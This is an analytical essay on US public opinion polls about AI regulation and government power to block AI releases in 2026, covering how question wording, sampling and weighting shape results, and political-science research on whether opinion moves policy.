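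Differences between the samples may explain part of the conflict. The AI Policy Institute interviewed likely voters, who are an atypical minority of young people, while the other two surveys covered all adults. Each age group also rests on a few hundred people or fewer, so small gaps mean little. No single one of these polls is enough to conclude that young people want fewer restrictions on AI companies.

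Polls consistently find women more worried about AI than men. Among voters polled by the AI Policy Institute, 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned than excited. Navigator Research found men evenly split between anxiety and hope, while 45% of women were anxious and 21% hopeful. Mothers were far more anxious than fathers, who were more hopeful than anxious. These questions measure feelings about AI in general, so they do not show that women are more supportive of government control of releases.

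Most people who use AI heavily or love it still want the government to do more, though heavy users are less likely to think so than non-users. Annenberg found that 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little, compared with 71% of people who had not used AI in the past month. In Navigator's survey, 57% of those who said they love the technology wanted more regulation of it.

### Changes since 2023

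Worry about the speed of AI is more common than it was three years ago. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* found that 49% of Americans thought AI development was too fast in 2023. In January 2024, Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* found 47% leaning towards slowing development and 24% towards speeding it up.

By February 2026, the share of Americans who thought AI was moving too quickly had reached 63%, according to the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. YouGov (2026) recorded 71% in early May, a month after Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do. The figure was 64% in late September, close to Pew's in February, and Gold (2026) reported in *The public wants a say in AI development* that only half of voters gave that answer in another September poll. Pollsters used different questions and samples,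 so these numbers are evidence of a rise since 2023 but not of a clear trend within 2026.

Comparisons are more reliable when the same pollster repeats a question. Annenberg asked in February and March whether the government had done too little, and asked mostly the same people again in June and July. The share who said it had rose from 65% to 68%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The executive order and the directive against Anthropic both came between the two rounds, but if people noticed them, few seem to have concluded that the government had done enough.

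Opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% between the same two rounds, which shows that opinion on AI can move quickly. Residents can see how a data centre affects their town's electricity and land, but few people would have noticed Fable 5's absence unless they used it or followed the news about it.

In Navigator's polls, support for more regulation rose slowly, by six points between December 2025 and October 2026. The priority people gave AI rose much faster, with the share who put it among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on tripling from 7% to 21%. Even so, 61% chose inflation and the cost of living.

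Support for regulating AI was already high before the events of 2026. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* cites a 2024 Pew survey in which 58% said the government had not gone far enough in regulating AI. Public concern therefore predates those events. Quinnipiac's results are consistent with this, since the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53% in September, barely changed from March.

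### Wanting the power while doubting the government

Nearly half of Americans appear to support giving the government power over AI releases while doubting that its AI policy will work. If 80% of adults would let the government block a risky system and about 67% doubt that its policy will ensure appropriate use, at least 47% must hold both views (80 + 67 − 100). This is only a rough estimate, because the figures come from different surveys a month apart.

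One reason is that they trust AI companies even less. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. In Verasight's survey, 43% thought the rules that AI companies proposed for their own industry were meant mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were meant mainly to protect the public. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published such proposals that month.

A person who trusts neither AI developers nor the government can still sensibly want the government to have a veto, because a dangerous model would then reach the public only if both the developer and officials misjudged the risk. Officials may also hold back a safe model, so the argument is strongest for people who fear a bad release more than a needless delay. In Annenberg's poll, 68% said there was too little regulation and 8% said there was too much, which suggests that most Americans fear a bad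 release more.

The same split helps to explain why people who dislike the government's record mostly object to inaction. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters said the administration and Congress don't take AI risks seriously, and wanted new regulations. In *Trump and AI*, 76% of likely voters put safety ahead of innovation, but 55% thought Trump did the opposite and only 13% thought he put safety first.

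People who think officials are too passive have no reason to deny them a new power. Dean Ball and other critics of the June order had nearly the opposite worry, that officials would use their power suddenly, secretly or against a company they disliked. None of the questions in the table covers that danger, so the majorities for blocking releases don't show whether the public shares the critics' worry.

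People may also judge the government's power over AI releases separately from whoever holds it. In *Trump and AI*, 86% of Democrats disapproved of the president's AI policy, yet Democrats were at least as willing as Republicans to let the government block a model. They may have been thinking of a future administration or of civil servants. Putting Democrats in charge would not reassure everyone, though. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that Democrats had a significant advantage on AI in September, but Labow reports almost a tie a week later, with 39% saying that neither party could do a good job.

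Many people would rather involve somebody outside politics. Navigator let people choose up to three bodies they would trust to regulate AI. Independent experts from outside government and industry came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration with 33%. AI companies and an international organisation each got 21%. Gallup found that 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests. The Future of Life Institute's respondents ranked international and independent scientific organisations, along with national regulators, above technology companies.

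Anthropic's proposal, with its independent evaluators, comes fairly close to this. The government's handling of Fable 5 did not.

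## How wording and knowledge change the poll answers

Many respondents know little about government control of AI releases beyond what the pollster tells them. Large majorities support reviewing and blocking releases, but the size of those majorities depends on how the poll describes the policy.

### Eight questions about federal oversight

In June the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% to 78%, and its lead over the alternative ranged from 36 to 70 points. The institute attributes the range to framing, but the full wording in its *AI Toplines* (2026) shows that the questions also described different policies.

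| What voters were considering | Support | Alternative or opposition | Objection in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails instead of no regulation | 78% | 8% | None |
| Safety tests by companies before release | 71% | 13% | Slower innovation, too much government control |
| Safety review instead of a focus on opportunity | 69% | 19% | Staying ahead of foreign competitors |
| Formal review, like that for drugs, instead of a light touch | 68% | 20% | Red tape, slower innovation |
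| Required instead of voluntary review | 65% | 22% | None |
| Formal review before release | 65% | 19% | Red tape, slower innovation, too much government control |
| Standards led by government instead of companies | 62% | 24% | Companies understand the technology best |
| National security tests by government experts | 59% | 23% | Too much government influence, slower development |

The 78% came from an easy choice between no new rules on developers and required guardrails against extreme risks, including "preventing AI from being used to create bioweapons". The question included no drawbacks of the guardrails and no benefits of doing without them. The 59% came from voters who had just read that government testing could give officials "too much influence over private technology companies".

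Objections don't explain the whole pattern. Safety tests run by companies won 71% support despite a warning about government control, while required review won 65% with no arguments on either side. Voters may prefer some policies to others. Support differed by only three points across the three most similar questions, which asked about formal or required review.

The institute also overstates the quality of its method. It says it paired each option in its forced-choice questions with the strongest objection, but two of the five questions contained no objection. It also says it used split-sample experiments, in which random groups see different versions of a question, so any difference in their answers must come from the wording or chance. But the toplines give no separate sample sizes for these eight questions, so the same people probably answered all of them, and those who had just supported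 testing may have felt some pressure to support review too.

One question was out of date. It described White House officials as considering an executive order on formal review, but Trump had signed his order, which set up a voluntary process, eight days before the interviews began.

### How the alternative changes the answer

In a forced-choice question, people can reject one option without much liking the other. For example, when the institute asked voters to choose between banning new data centres in their community and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose to allow them. When the alternative was data centres with AI guardrails, 38% chose the same ban and 47% chose the guardrails.

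A voter who likes regulated data centres best and unregulated ones least would choose the ban in the first question and the guardrails in the second, without changing their mind. If nobody switched in the other direction, about 19% of voters ranked the options this way. The 57% therefore includes many people who objected more to the lack of rules than to building data centres.

It is unclear which guardrails persuaded voters. The guardrails covered safety, security and transparency, but also job protections such as retraining for workers. Some voters may have cared about the jobs and not about AI safety.

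The institute's proposed ban on more powerful AI systems lost even more support, 42 points, when guardrails replaced no regulation as the alternative.

Other pollsters asked about data centres without mentioning rules for AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed new ones in their area. A quarter did so, but 61% were opposed. In September Quinnipiac found 72% opposed, up from 65% in March, according to Claims Journal. Polls taken within four months therefore gave figures of 38%, 57%, 61% and 72% for opposition to local data centres.

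When Verasight asked who should have the final say in safety disputes, it offered only the government, AI companies or "not sure" as answers. People who would rather leave the decision to independent experts could not say so, and some of them may be among the 49% who chose the government.

### Premises, agreement and costs

The strong support for letting the government block a release depended on the premise that the AI system "is found to pose a risk". The question, in Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), did not specify who would make that finding, on what evidence, or how serious the risk had to be.

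Verasight's question about the blocking power also gave people no way to say they were unsure: 81% were in favour and the other 19% were against. The same people could decline to take a side on two other questions, and many did.

| Verasight's question | For the government's side | Against it, or for the company | No opinion | Government's share of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to block a system found to pose a risk | 81% | 19% | Not offered | 81% |
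| Final say in safety disputes | 49% | 15% | 35% | About 76% |
| Trust to judge whether the model is safe | 30% | 14% | 56% | About 68% |

Support for the government fell by 51 points from the top of this table to the bottom, but by only about 13 points among people who took a side. Most of the fall therefore came from people who had no opinion, not from people who preferred the company. If Verasight had pressed those with no opinion to choose, they might not have split in the same proportions as the people who took a side.

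Statements that people can only agree or disagree with tend to get even higher support, because some respondents agree with almost anything that sounds reasonable. The AI Policy Institute tested three, and between 82% and 86% of voters agreed with each, more than supported any of the eight oversight policies. The most popular was that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", with no mention of who would control it or what it would cost. Another combined a claim that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI with a demand that Congress address it, so voters who agreed with only one part had no accurate answer.

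This format can also make people look more enthusiastic about AI. In Verasight's survey, 47% agreed that they were excited about the possibilities AI brings to their lives, and 60% agreed that they were anxious about its rise, so at least 7% agreed with both. The AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they were more excited or more concerned, and only 18% were more excited. The samples and wording differed, but much of the gap is probably because Verasight let people express both feelings.

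Pollsters can also raise support for a policy by leaving out its drawbacks. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a poll for a progressive advocacy group, asked whether companies should have to prove their systems are safe before releasing them. The question mentioned no drawbacks, and 76% of adults said yes, while 12% said no. In the published results, it comes just after a question about whether AI could help develop weapons or blackmail users. If respondents saw the questions in that order, they had just been thinking about the dangers of AI.

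Mentioning a drawback does not always reduce support. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, a large majority supported independent safety standards even if that meant slower development. But most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so they may see a slower pace as a benefit. A harder test would be to mention the possible loss of something they want to keep, such as jobs, cheaper services or a lead over China.

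### What the margin of error covers

Chance also affects poll results, because another sample would give slightly different answers. For a simple random sample of n people, the usual margin of error for a result near 50% is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n). With 1,007 people, that is about 3.1 percentage points. The AI Policy Institute reports a margin of 4.2 points, the margin for a random sample of about 545 people.

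The difference comes largely from weighting. If a sample has too few people from some group, the pollster counts each of their answers more heavily. This makes the sample more like the electorate, but the result depends more on those few people. Dividing 1,007 by 545 gives a "design effect" of about 1.85, the factor by which weighting increased the variance of the estimate.

| Poll | People interviewed | Margin for a simple random sample | Reported margin | Effective sample |
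|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 | ±3.1 | ±4.2 | About 545 |
| Verasight | 1,690 | ±2.4 | ±2.8 | About 1,225 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 | ±2.7 | ±3.5 | About 790 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,202 | ±2.8 | ±3.5 | About 785 |

The margin of error is wider for a lead than for a single percentage, because a person who switches sides changes both percentages. With an effective sample of 545, the 43-point lead for required over voluntary review has a margin of about 7 points, so chance cannot explain it. The 9-point lead for data centres with guardrails over a ban has a margin of nearly 8 points, so it is much less certain. The 19-point fall in support for the ban is too large to be due to chance, even if each version of the question went to only half the sample.

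If weighting affected the institute's smallest age bands, of 200 to 400 voters, as much as the full sample, their margins of error would be roughly 7 to 9 points. The poll found that 50% of voters under 35 wanted required review, but the true share could then easily be a clear majority or a clear minority.

Members of an opt-in panel chose to join, which may be the largest problem with such a panel, and neither margin of error (3.1 or 4.2 points) accounts for it. The institute weighted its sample by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote. If volunteers worry more about AI than other people who match them on all five, the weights can't correct for it. If they were five points more likely to support review, interviewing 100,000 of them would shrink the margin of error to almost nothing, but the result would still be five points too high.

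In 2023 the institute paid the polling company YouGov to repeat a set of the institute's questions, and YouGov got similar results. But YouGov's panel also consists of volunteers, so both panels could have the same bias. Annenberg's random panel would be a better check, but Annenberg did not ask the institute's questions about releases.

### What people knew about the Anthropic dispute

Verasight interviewed people about a week after Anthropic switched off Fable 5, and 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion on whom to trust. The 44% who chose a side trusted the government twice as much as Anthropic, but Verasight attributed this view to Americans in general in its heading.

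Only 51% of Verasight's sample recognised Anthropic's Claude, while 90% recognised ChatGPT. Among those who recognised any AI tool, 9% had used Claude in the past month.

In March, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (*What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, 2026) found that 47% of registered voters had heard of Anthropic and 74% of OpenAI. They included an invented company, Moros, to catch people who ticked every name, and only 1.8% claimed to know it. Awareness of Anthropic was 20 points higher among Democrats than Republicans, and 26 points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among those with no more than a high school education. People with an opinion about Anthropic are therefore unlikely to be representative of the country.

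Views about AI in general seem firmer. Only 5% of Annenberg's sample had heard nothing about it. Annenberg also measured the correlation between people's answers in the spring and summer, where 1 means the answers line up perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.64 for the effect people expected AI to have on the country, almost the same as the 0.66 for how often they used AI. Random answers would not have been that consistent. Annenberg published no correlation for its question about regulation, so these figures are only indirect evidence that views on government control are stable.

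### The Pentagon poll of February 2026

Four months before the shutdown, the public seemed to side with the company against the government. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, had Morning Consult survey 1,976 adults on 25 February, when the Pentagon was demanding fewer limits on its use of Claude. According to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 67% thought technology companies had a responsibility to set limits on how people use their products, even if the government wanted to use them differently.

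Support fell when the survey spelled out the choice. With that wording, 53% would let AI companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29% would require them to give the military full access. People agree more readily that a company has a responsibility than that it should prevail over the armed forces.

Two weeks later, Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) gave registered voters the option of a compromise. It found that 42% would let the company decide, 23% wanted a compromise and 17% sided with the military. Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) found that opposition to letting the government compel companies to provide unrestricted access also depended on the purpose, with 53% opposed for military operations and 66% for analysing citizens' data.

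Republicans and Democrats split when a poll question named the two sides in a dispute. ITIF found that 65% of Republicans thought companies had a responsibility to set limits, and 43% would allow companies to restrict military uses. But when Change Research described a dispute between Anthropic and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, only 14% of Republicans sided with Anthropic and 62% sided with Hegseth. Among Democrats, 78% sided with Anthropic.

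In its June survey, Verasight told half its sample that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed giving the public half of AI companies' stock, and told the other half only that a senator had proposed it. Support was 69% without his name and 64% with it, a difference just within what chance could produce. Republican support fell further, from 59% without his name to 48% with it.

The February and June results need not conflict, because the government had a different role in each case. In February it was a customer that wanted to use AI in ways Anthropic had forbidden. In June it was a regulator, and Anthropic wanted to keep selling a model that officials considered unsafe. Someone who wants either side to be able to stop a dangerous use could back Anthropic in February and the government in June.

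Loyalty to one side explains the results less well. Democrats strongly preferred Anthropic to Hegseth in March, but leaned towards the government in June. However, the two polls used different samples, and many people knew little about either dispute. ITIF found that 56% had heard little or nothing about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, while 12% had heard a lot.

### Rival polls on California's SB 1047

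The AI Policy Institute, which wrote all eight of its poll questions, favours regulation. In 2024, opponents of California's Senate Bill 1047 wrote poll questions too. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to prepare safety plans, and would have let the state's attorney general sue developers that failed to take proper care.

In July, the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI SB1047 California Poll Topline* (2024) reported 59% in favour of SB 1047 and 20% against, after a question that included brief arguments from both sides. A month later, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), from the polling firm Bold Decision, reported 28% in favour and 46% against.

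Bold Decision conducted its poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill. Respondents first read that AI could bring the state up to 11 million jobs. They then read that the bill would make "small startup companies" risk tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California. The question included no argument for the bill.

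The Chamber told The American Prospect, a progressive magazine, that the question came directly from the bill's language on penalties. But the bill covered only developers that spent more than $100 million training a model, which few small start-ups could do. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called the poll manipulative. Even so, the question did not produce a majority against the bill.

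A May poll for the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, found 77% support. Support for the bill varied by 49 points between the most and least favourable polls in about three months. Lawmakers amended the bill during that time, but the amendments were much smaller than the differences in the polls' wording.

Chance cannot explain the gap either. The institute reported a margin of error of 5.2 points for 1,000 respondents, and Bold Decision reported 3.09 points for 1,005. Bold Decision's figure is the margin for a random sample of that size, with no allowance for weighting, so it doesn't show that its poll was more precise.

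In September the institute wrote a new poll with Dean Ball, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center and a critic of the bill. AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* describes a question that listed the bill's requirements, its opponents' fears for competition and open-source AI, and its supporters' fears of cyberattacks and biological weapons. Support was 62%, close to the institute's July result. Because a critic had agreed to the question, this is the best evidence that Bold Decision's wording had made a popular bill appear unpopular.

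| Poll, 2024 | What respondents read | Support | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July | Brief arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | Costs and objections only | 28% | 46% |
| AI Policy Institute and Ball, September | The bill's contents and arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |
| The same poll, later question | Further arguments from both sides | 54% | 28% |
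| The same poll, later question | Names of prominent supporters and opponents | 48% | 33% |

The joint poll also found that supporters' lead shrank from 37 points to 26 when voters weighed further arguments, and to 15 when they learned who was on each side. The named opponents included two well-known Democrats, Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed. Between the opening question and the one that named the two sides, support fell from 68% to 50% among Democrats, but only from 53% to 47% among Republicans.

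## Whether public opinion shapes AI policy

In June, 59% of voters supported even the least popular of the eight oversight policies that the AI Policy Institute tested. If American policy followed opinion closely, the country would now require review of frontier models before release. Instead it has a voluntary process with secret terms. That gap doesn't prove that the public has no influence, because American government is slow to adopt even very popular changes, and public opinion can also stop a policy.

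### When policy follows opinion

Policy responsiveness is how closely government policy tracks public opinion. In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, Page and Shapiro (1983) compared American polls with policy from 1935 to 1979. They found that policy often changed in line with opinion, especially when the shift was large and lasting and people cared about the issue. They thought opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion, but they warned against concluding that American government is always responsive.

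Policy can also match opinion by coincidence. If most citizens, the rich and business groups all want a tax credit and Congress passes one, nobody can tell from the polls whose wishes counted. Gilens and Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), tried to separate the influence of these groups. They checked whether the government adopted each of 1,779 policy changes within four years of pollsters asking about it, using polls from 1981 to 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes (the 50th percentile of income) and the well-off (the 90th), and recorded which interest groups were for or against it.

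The table gives their results. Each coefficient is roughly the change in the probability of adoption when support goes from its lowest to its highest level in the data.

| Whose preferences | Coefficient when tested alone | Coefficient when tested with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-income citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Well-off citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Each group seems to have influence when tested alone, but the influence of middle-income citizens almost disappears when the groups are tested together. In the statistical model, with the other groups held neutral, a proposal had an 18% chance of adoption if one in five well-off people favoured it and a 45% chance if four in five did.

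Critics object that middle-income and well-off people agree too often for this method to separate their influence. The correlation between their preferences was 0.78, even after Gilens and Page corrected for errors in the polls. Bashir (2015) tested the method on simulated data. When he set the true coefficient for middle-income citizens at about 0.4, more than half that of the well-off, the method still estimated it at essentially zero in over 20% of runs. Gilens and Page published a reply to this criticism.

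In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien used the same data to count how often each income group got its way. Majorities of the two groups agreed on 89.6% of the policies. On the remaining 185, the well-off got their way 53% of the time, a lead small enough to be due to chance. Proposals for new policies passed 37% of the time when only the well-off favoured them, against 26% when only the middle did.

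Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that policy ends up about where it would if officials followed the middle class and ignored the well-off. His later article, *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (2026), criticises studies that look only at policies on which income groups differ. It shows that this choice can produce Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups of cases hides or reverses a pattern that holds within each group. The count by Branham and colleagues may have the same weakness, since it is also based on cases of disagreement. Enns co-founded Verasight, the company behind the June poll on blocking releases.

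The claim that ordinary Americans have almost no influence is therefore doubtful. It is harder to dispute the simpler finding that when 80% of the public wanted a change, the government made it within four years only about 43% of the time. In June 2026, about 80% of adults supported letting the government block a risky AI system, so it is not surprising that Congress had not created that power by December.

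These studies also provide little evidence about billionaires. People at the 90th income percentile are well-off professionals, and no ordinary survey includes enough people like Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg to measure what they want. Gilens and Page acknowledge that the truly wealthy may have more political influence than the people they studied.

### The public as a thermostat

Pollsters usually ask whether people want more or less of something, and the answer depends on how much they think they already have. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, expressed this as an equation:

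R = P* − P

P* is the level of policy the public prefers, P is the current level, and R is the public's demand for more. A thermostat works similarly, turning the heat on when a room is colder than its setting and off once the room is warm.

Suppose people could rate the strictness of AI oversight from 0 (none) to 100 (a ban). The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | Preferred level (P*) | Current level (P) | Demand for more (R) |
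|---|---|---|---|
| Little oversight | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| The government tightens the rules | 60 | 35 | 25 |
| An accident alarms people | 75 | 35 | 40 |
| The government goes too far | 75 | 80 | −5 |

In the third row, demand for more regulation is as high as at the start, although the rules are stricter. A politician who looked only at demand might wrongly conclude that the new rules had achieved nothing. In the last row, people want less regulation, even though they prefer much stricter rules than they did at first.

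Wlezien tested the model on federal spending. He subtracted the share of people who thought the government spent too much from the share who thought it spent too little, and compared the difference with the money Congress had approved. When Congress approved more money for defence or for a set of five social programmes, demand for further spending fell. He expected this only where policy was clear and people cared about it.

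By the same measure, net demand for AI regulation was 60 points (68% minus 8%) in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer poll. If people saw Trump's order and the directive against Anthropic as real regulation, demand should have fallen. But the share who thought the government had done too little hardly changed from the spring.

People may not have noticed the government's actions, or they may have thought a voluntary process changed nothing. Their preferred level of regulation, P*, may also have risen as fast as policy did. It is hard to tell which, because nobody can observe P* directly. For defence spending, Wlezien used Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union as a stand-in. A researcher studying AI would need a similar stand-in and a way to measure oversight, which has no equivalent of a budget figure. Keeping the August framework secret makes this harder, since people cannot adjust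 their demands to rules they have never seen.

### Why it matters how much voters care

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, above all when they vote. In *Degrees of Democracy* (2009), Soroka and Wlezien describe how people who care about an issue watch what politicians do about it, which gives politicians a reason to follow public opinion. Politicians can ignore opinion at little risk if people don't care about the issue.

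A majority can have less influence than a smaller group that cares more about the issue. Imagine a district where 80,000 voters want AI models reviewed before release and 15,000 do not. If one supporter in a hundred would change their vote over the issue, a candidate who opposes review loses 800 votes. If one opponent in ten would, a candidate who supports review loses 1,500. Opposing review is then the safer choice, even though most of the district wants it and even without any campaign donations.

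Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) found in early June that about 68% of American adults had seen news about AI at least weekly in the past month. But people who hear about an issue do not necessarily vote based on it. When Navigator Research asked people in October to choose five priorities for the president and Congress, almost three times as many chose the cost of living as chose AI.

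Groups with a stake in AI policy describe it as more important than that. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that wants AI guardrails and copyright protection, called AI a "vote-moving issue" after commissioning a poll. Harbath, in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, reported that 81% of voters thought it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. A voter can call any number of plans important, so that figure doesn't show that AI would decide many votes. Navigator's question is a better measure of salience because people could pick only five issues.

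Politicians may also gain little by campaigning on AI. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* tested, in several countries, competing political narratives about the economic effects of AI and automation. The narratives changed which policies people preferred but made them less willing to take political action. That would help explain why politicians hesitate to make AI a major issue, although a message about dangerous models could have a different effect from one about jobs.

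### The order Trump cancelled, then signed

Trump's executive order on AI is a useful test of these theories because he cancelled one version on 21 May and signed another on 2 June.

Officials from several agencies spent weeks negotiating the text of the executive order. According to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026), the White House shared a draft with companies late on Tuesday 19 May. The draft would have let developers volunteer their most advanced models for testing before release, in a programme run by the Treasury. Most accounts put the review period at up to 90 days, although SiliconANGLE gave it as at least 90.

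Trump was under pressure from his own side to act. The letter from Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters, organised by the conservative group Humans First, came out that week. Polls from early May had found that large majorities of Republicans favoured compulsory testing. Kahn reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for the voluntary plan.

David Sacks had attended official briefings on the order, and officials believed he supported it. The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reported that he began raising concerns the night before the signing and called Trump on Thursday morning, which surprised White House staff. Musk and Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Semafor reported that the industry's campaign succeeded because it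 appealed to officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office who wanted faster AI development. Musk denied killing the order.

Trump called off the ceremony hours before it was due to start, while some of the executives he had invited were already travelling to Washington. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

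Twelve days later, Trump signed an order with a 30-day review period, without the planned ceremony. The Associated Press reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026) that it was not immediately clear how much the text differed from the earlier version.

At least five explanations fit some of this.

| Possible influence | What supports it | What it leaves unexplained |
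|---|---|---|
| Public opinion | Most people wanted review, and Trump eventually signed an order | The same majority existed when he cancelled; most voters wanted compulsory review |
| The letter from Trump's supporters | He signed within two weeks of it | It asked for government approval of models, which the order does not require |
| The calls from Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg | He cancelled within hours, and the review period fell to a third of its length | He signed an order anyway |
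| Trump's own dislike of regulation | His stated reasons; a source told Axios that he "just hates regulation" | He had agreed to a signing and later went through with one |
| Fear of what Mythos could do | The White House took up the order after Mythos appeared | The danger was much the same on 21 May and 2 June |

The calls are the best explanation for the cancellation, because they came just before it and little else had changed since Trump invited the executives. But he may have wanted an excuse to back out. Axios' source said the main reason was his dislike of regulation, and SiliconANGLE cited a report that poor attendance also played a part, since Zuckerberg, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman had all said they could not come. A technology industry source also told Axios that people questioned why the Treasury should lead the work. Most of these accounts come from anonymous sources, and anyone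 who helped to stop the order had a reason to exaggerate their role.

The calls are a weaker explanation for why Trump signed the order. If the three men had been able to veto the policy, Trump would presumably have dropped it. They may have won a shorter review instead, but the public accounts do not establish who asked for 30 days. Public opinion may have helped persuade Trump to sign an order, but little evidence suggests that it affected how strict the order was, since both versions were voluntary.

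This is also a poor case for testing whether business gets the policies it wants, because business was divided. Gilens and Page subtract the number of interest groups opposed to a policy from the number in favour. With Anthropic and OpenAI on one side and the heads of Meta and xAI on the other, a similar calculation would come out near zero. The opponents differed in being able to reach the president by phone on the right morning.

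Public opinion had even less influence on the export control directive of 12 June. People learned about the jailbreak only after Anthropic had switched off its models, so they could not have demanded action against it.

### What legislators respond to

Researchers have more evidence on state legislators, because there are over 7,000 of them and their votes are public. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information, and a control group only described the think tank. Schiff and Schiff recorded which offices clicked on links, registered for a webinar or attended it.

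Legislators' offices were 28% more likely to respond to emails with expert information than to control emails, and 34% more likely to respond to emails with stories. The difference between the two is too small to show that stories work better. Legislators were as interested in AI's ethical problems as in technological competition.

The experiment is good evidence that a small organisation can get legislators' attention with a well-written email. It didn't test whether the emails changed any votes, and none of the emails included information about what constituents wanted. A stronger test of public influence would be to send a random half of the offices a poll of their own district, then compare how the two halves voted on an AI bill.

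In December 2021 the same researchers invited 7,355 legislators to take a survey. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff published the results in 2026 in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. Only 129 legislators responded, or about 2%, and they may have cared more about AI than their colleagues did. Of those who responded, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans.

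Legislators in the survey also ranked seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did and were more likely to want input from the public, while Democrats leaned more towards academics, the federal government and international bodies. Legislators have a reason to say they listen to the public, so their actions are better evidence of its influence.

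Jacobson and colleagues also examined how four state AI laws passed. In Colorado in 2021, insurers and chambers of commerce opposed a bill on the use of AI in insurance pricing or asked for major changes to it, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. Industry lost because Democrats held a majority and passed the bill on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics backed a Colorado bill restricting facial recognition, and it won more Republican support.

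The sponsor of a 2019 Idaho bill on AI tools used in bail decisions first wanted proof that the tools were free of racial bias. When other legislators objected, he settled for making the tools' data and documents public, and the bill became law with support from both parties. Legislators agreed more easily when a bill required little. Trump's order may likewise have been easier for companies and officials to accept because it was voluntary.

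The public can also influence what politicians pay attention to. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff compared about five million Twitter messages about AI with messages from members of Congress. When the public talked more about AI, members of Congress later did too, but public discussion of its ethical and social problems had no such effect. Twitter users are an unusual sample of voters, and they and members of Congress may have been reacting to the same news.

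Formal consultations seem to have had less influence on policy. George Washington University's *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* (2025) describes research by Michael Moreno and Susan Ariel Aaronson on consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia. Fewer than 1% of citizens took part, and officials rarely showed whether the responses had affected their decisions. Such low participation gave officials some reason to doubt that the comments represented the public.

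In *Making AI policy* (Grossmann), a podcast for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi reports that partisan alignments and the capacity of a state's institutions also affect which AI policies it adopts. Two states whose residents hold the same views could therefore adopt different laws.

### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators rewrote the provision to pressure states through federal funding. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

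The moratorium's defeat matched public opinion. In a May 2025 survey commissioned by Common Sense Media, an organisation that campaigns on children's use of technology, nearly three in five likely voters opposed the moratorium, as did half of Republicans. The survey is included in *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a collection of polls compiled by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group.

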